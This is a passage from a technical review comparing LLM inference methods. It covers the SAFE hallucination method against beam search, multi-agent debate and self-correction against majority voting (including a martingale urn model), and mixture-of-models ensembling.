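| SAFE | 89.0% | 86.5% | 82.6% |

The three older methods all scored below beam search. SAFE beat it on two subsets, but its precision and recall show the same shift towards "Yes". On the adversarial subset, SAFE missed fewer objects than beam search (18% compared with 24%) but reported nearly twice as many absent ones (17% compared with 9%). The most important baseline for SAFE is therefore beam search with a fixed bias added.

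SAFE's signal is also a weak detector of hallucinations. On 50 images, it ranked a hallucinated token as less grounded than a correct one 59% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that the entropy of the next-token distribution did worse, at 38%, but reversing its ranking gives 62%, slightly better than SAFE's signal.

The best evidence for SAFE comes from MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, where it scored 3.55 and beam search scored 1.49. A shift towards answering "Yes" does not obviously explain so large a gap. Zhao and colleagues urge caution because a single language model judged the answers and may have favoured SAFE's more conservative style. Blind human ratings of the same answers would test whether it did.

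## Debate and self-correction compared with more samples and a vote

Some methods generate several complete replies to produce one answer. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In self-correction, a single model rereads and revises its answer. In a mixture, different models contribute replies. The simple baseline for all three is to draw independent replies from one model and return the most common answer, called majority voting or self-consistency.

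### What a vote achieves

Suppose three independent answers to a two-way question are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three independent answers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and a vote of five 83.7% of the time. Voting makes the model's more likely answer win more often, so if each answer is right only 30% of the time, a vote of three is right 21.6% of the time.

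With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one to win the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a lower bound on the vote's accuracy that approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The bound applies once there are more than K/Δ² answers, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the most likely wrong one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, the bound requires more than 100 answers, though in practice a vote helps with far fewer.

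These calculations assume that errors vary from one sample to the next. A model that scores 70% because it always solves the same 70% of questions gains nothing from voting, and the strongest models are close to that consistent. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.4% on a law-school admission test both with one answer and with a vote of five. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 answers. Small models gave less consistent answers and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points from voting. Agreement is also a weak sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between the two in all twelve of its tests, but never above 0.6.

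### Why debate is neutral in the simplest model

Choi and colleagues model what happens when identical agents debate. Their belief model works like an urn of coloured balls:

1. Each agent starts with the same urn, which has one colour for each possible answer. The share of balls in the right colour is the agent's belief in the right answer, p.
2. The agent answers by drawing a colour at random and putting the ball back.
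3. It reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.
4. It answers again from the new urn. After the last round, the agents vote.

(Formally, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, and its parameters play the role of the balls.)

If the urn holds A balls, pA of them have the right colour. Each of the N answers is right with probability p, so on average the agent adds pN balls of the right colour. Its expected new belief is

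(pA + pN)/(A + N) = p.

For example, suppose an agent has six right balls out of ten and reads five answers. On average, three are right, so it ends with nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. Its belief rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 40% if none are, but across all possible outcomes the changes average to zero. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

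This result applies to the average agent, not the final vote. After a debate, the agents have all read the same answers, so their errors tend to coincide and the vote combines less independent information. Suppose the three agents in the 70% example each give their own starting belief the weight of a single answer. A vote after one round of debate is then right 74.5% of the time, down from 78.4% without debate. If each agent starts at 30%, the same round raises the vote's accuracy from 21.6% to 25.5%. A debate that adds no information can therefore appear to help on hard questions.

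The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, and for an agent that reads only itself. It can fail if the agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours. The model also leaves out the fact that agents in real debates read each other's reasoning and may be able to judge it.

### The experiments behind the result

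Choi and colleagues used seven benchmarks to compare debates among five agents with a vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy for the form of debate in which each agent reads all the other agents' replies for two rounds. This form takes 15 replies, while the vote takes five.

| Model and benchmarks | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
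| Arithmetic and GSM8K | 84.3% | 96.5% | 82.3% |
| The other five | 67.2% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic and GSM8K | 73.6% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| The other five | 57.4% | 66.1% | 64.7% |

On both models, the vote had a higher average than all nine versions of debate tested. For Qwen, though, the lead came entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks, and debate was slightly ahead on the other five.

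The martingale doesn't explain the mathematics results either. It predicts that debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average, but accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell from 81% for Qwen alone to 54% for the average agent after the first exchange. It then stayed at about 49% for the remaining rounds, so the theory fits the later rounds much better than the first. The cause of the first drop is unclear, but replies were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut some revisions short.

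A more direct test supports the theory. On a set of logic questions, Choi and colleagues reran the next round of debate five times from the same point and compared the agents' average accuracy after the round with their accuracy before it. The two differed by no more than 2.3 points in all six comparisons.

They also found that the way answers are extracted from the text can change which method scores higher. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when a parser from earlier work extracted the answers. When every agent had to state its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect how easily a program could read the answers.

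A final experiment locked each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on the logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate and 54% for the vote. Locking answers this way requires an answer key, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows how much debate could gain from a signal that favours the right answer.

### Adding information to the exchange

In exact speculative sampling, the draft model doesn't affect the output distribution for any input. Debate, by contrast, is equivalent to taking more samples and voting only on average, and only while nothing in the exchange favours the right answer. The equivalence fails once some component adds new information, which several papers from 2026 try to do.

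#### Reasoning that agents can judge

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that agents only count answers. It splits debate's gain over a vote on the first answers into three parts: right answers that were outvoted and that debate recovers, right answers that nobody had proposed and that debate finds, and right votes that debate overturns, which count against it. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the right answer is outvoted on 15%, and it is absent on 15%. If debate recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, finds 10% of the absent ones and overturns 5% of the right votes, the gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 points. If it overturns 11% of the right votes instead, the gain disappears.

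To test whether reasoning carries information, they took questions on which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and showed an agent another agent's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. The reasoning was either correct or wrong, and both versions were the same length. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent gave the right answer higher odds after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning. The average difference in log-odds was 2.0 to 5.5, and a difference of 2 multiplies the odds by about seven. This placebo-controlled comparison is good evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers.

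It is less certain whether the effect is large enough to beat voting. Zhao and colleagues compared debates among four agents with a vote of 20 samples, at roughly equal compute. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and the vote averaged 71.6%. On OLMo3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. But most of the Qwen gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. The methods also used different sampling settings, which could have affected the comparison.

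#### Confidence and diversity

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drop the assumption that every answer counts equally. Their agents state a confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers add more balls to the urn. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are more often right. In the earlier example, if the three right answers add two balls each and the two wrong ones add one each, the agent ends with 12 right balls out of 18, or 67% instead of 60%.

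Language models are often confidently wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to state and use confidence accurately. They also made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping five that included as many distinct answers as possible. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1% with both changes and 33.5% with a vote. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2% with both changes and 29.0% with a vote.

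Training may explain most of that. Agents trained to pick the best answer, without a reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.3% and 35.0%. Across all eight benchmarks, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. The results don't include a vote among independent answers from the trained models, which would show how much of the gain comes from better agents rather than better debate.

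Selecting for variety can also reduce the share of right answers. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain two right answers and three wrong ones. The right answer is certain to be in the debate, but its share has fallen from 70% to 40%. The theorem for this step assumes that increasing the number of distinct answers never makes success less likely, which may not hold on easy questions.

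#### Debating only when in doubt

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, discuss the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues. The theorem shows that debate beats voting, assuming that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative and that agents respond to this evidence as Bayesian reasoners would. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions.

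Yoa and colleagues' method, LASE, gives agents different roles. A leader answers and consults other agents, one at a time, only if its token probabilities suggest that it is uncertain. The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
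| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |

LASE's lead over the vote is only four questions out of 500, so the reduction in tokens is the more important result. The accompanying theorem adds little support because it assumes that seeing a correct answer raises the leader's accuracy by a fixed amount and that consultation otherwise does no harm, and a gain follows almost immediately from those assumptions. A better test would keep the same trigger but use the extra tokens for independent answers and a vote. If this performed as well, the reduction would come from choosing when to use more tokens rather than from the discussion.

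### Self-correction and training to criticise

In the urn model, an agent that rereads its own answer adds one ball of the colour it has just drawn, so the same proof shows that revising doesn't change its expected accuracy. An agent that starts at 70% is still right 70% of the time, on average, after two revisions, which takes three calls in total. A majority vote over three independent answers also takes three calls, and it is right 78.4% of the time.

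Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. According to *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), they also found that self-consistency beat debate when both used the same number of responses.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can change this, and adds a private critique to the urn model. After reading the others' answers, an agent also adds balls according to its own judgement. Its expected belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of these extra balls is larger than its current belief. Suppose the agent with six right balls out of ten reads five answers, three of them right, and adds a ball for each. If it then adds five balls of its own, four of them right, it ends with 13 right balls out of 20, and its belief has risen from 60% to 65%.

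The gains shrink from round to round because, in the urn model, each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills. The agents' answers also become more alike. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, N answers count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones in Liu and colleagues' bound. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers count as about 1.7 independent ones.

They trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding both a good first answer and a good final answer, which the model wrote after reading two of its own attempts. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Each debate had five agents and one round of revision, so it took ten replies.

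| Model | Ordinary training: vote of 5 | After debate | Debate training: vote of 5 | After debate | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

Debate added almost nothing to a vote of five for models with ordinary reasoning training, as the martingale model predicts, but it added 1.7 to 4.9 points for models trained to debate. The debate-trained models therefore seem to have learned to judge solutions. The new information comes from the answer key used in training, so the inference procedure alone doesn't account for the gain.

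The last column gives results for a vote among samples from the same debate-trained models, without debate. The vote uses 32 samples on three of the benchmarks and four samples on the other, and it beats debate for every model. But on those three benchmarks it takes about three times as many replies as debate, so the comparison is unfair to debate. A vote of ten samples would be fair, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. Without that comparison, their results show only that training makes debate better than a vote with half as many replies, which is a weaker claim than beating voting at equal compute.

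Voting also has a limit on the strongest models, because more samples can't fix an error that the model repeats in every sample, as GPT-5 usually did on the law-school test. Revision could fix such an error, but only if it adds something the first attempt lacked, such as the result of running a program.

### Mixtures of models

A common way to combine models in an ensemble is to average their next-token distributions, with weights that add up to 1, and sample from the result. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that picking one model at random for each token, with those weights as probabilities, gives exactly the same distribution. If model i has weight λᵢ and gives token v the probability pᵢ(v), both procedures produce v with probability Σ λᵢ · pᵢ(v). Picking at random requires running only one model at each step,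 which made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times faster.

When the answer is a single token, the expected accuracy of sampling from an ensemble is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best member.

The reduction doesn't cover greedy decoding. Suppose one model gives token A 60% and token B 40%, while another gives them 10% and 90%. The equal-weight average is 35% and 65%, so greedy decoding from the ensemble always picks B. Choosing a model at random and taking its top token picks A half the time. BlendIn takes the top token of an average, so it doesn't reduce to random switching.

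In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a prompt, and another model, the aggregator, writes a final reply based on their answers. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six different models with six samples from the best one and kept the same aggregator. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions, rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. The best model alone scored 53.1%, so combining replies helped, but it helped more when they all came from the best model.

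Li and colleagues then tested three specialist models on general knowledge, code and mathematics. A single answer from the relevant specialist beat all 13 mixtures on code (49.5% against at most 47.0%) and mathematics (69.6% against at most 67.6%). They attribute such results to a trade-off. Adding models makes the replies more varied but often lowers their average quality, which affects the final answer more than variety does.

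The single-model version requires someone to know in advance which model is best at the task, which might not be possible in a deployed system. Li and colleagues also built a test that combined all three subjects, so that no single model was best throughout. Two of the mixtures scored higher on that test, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.
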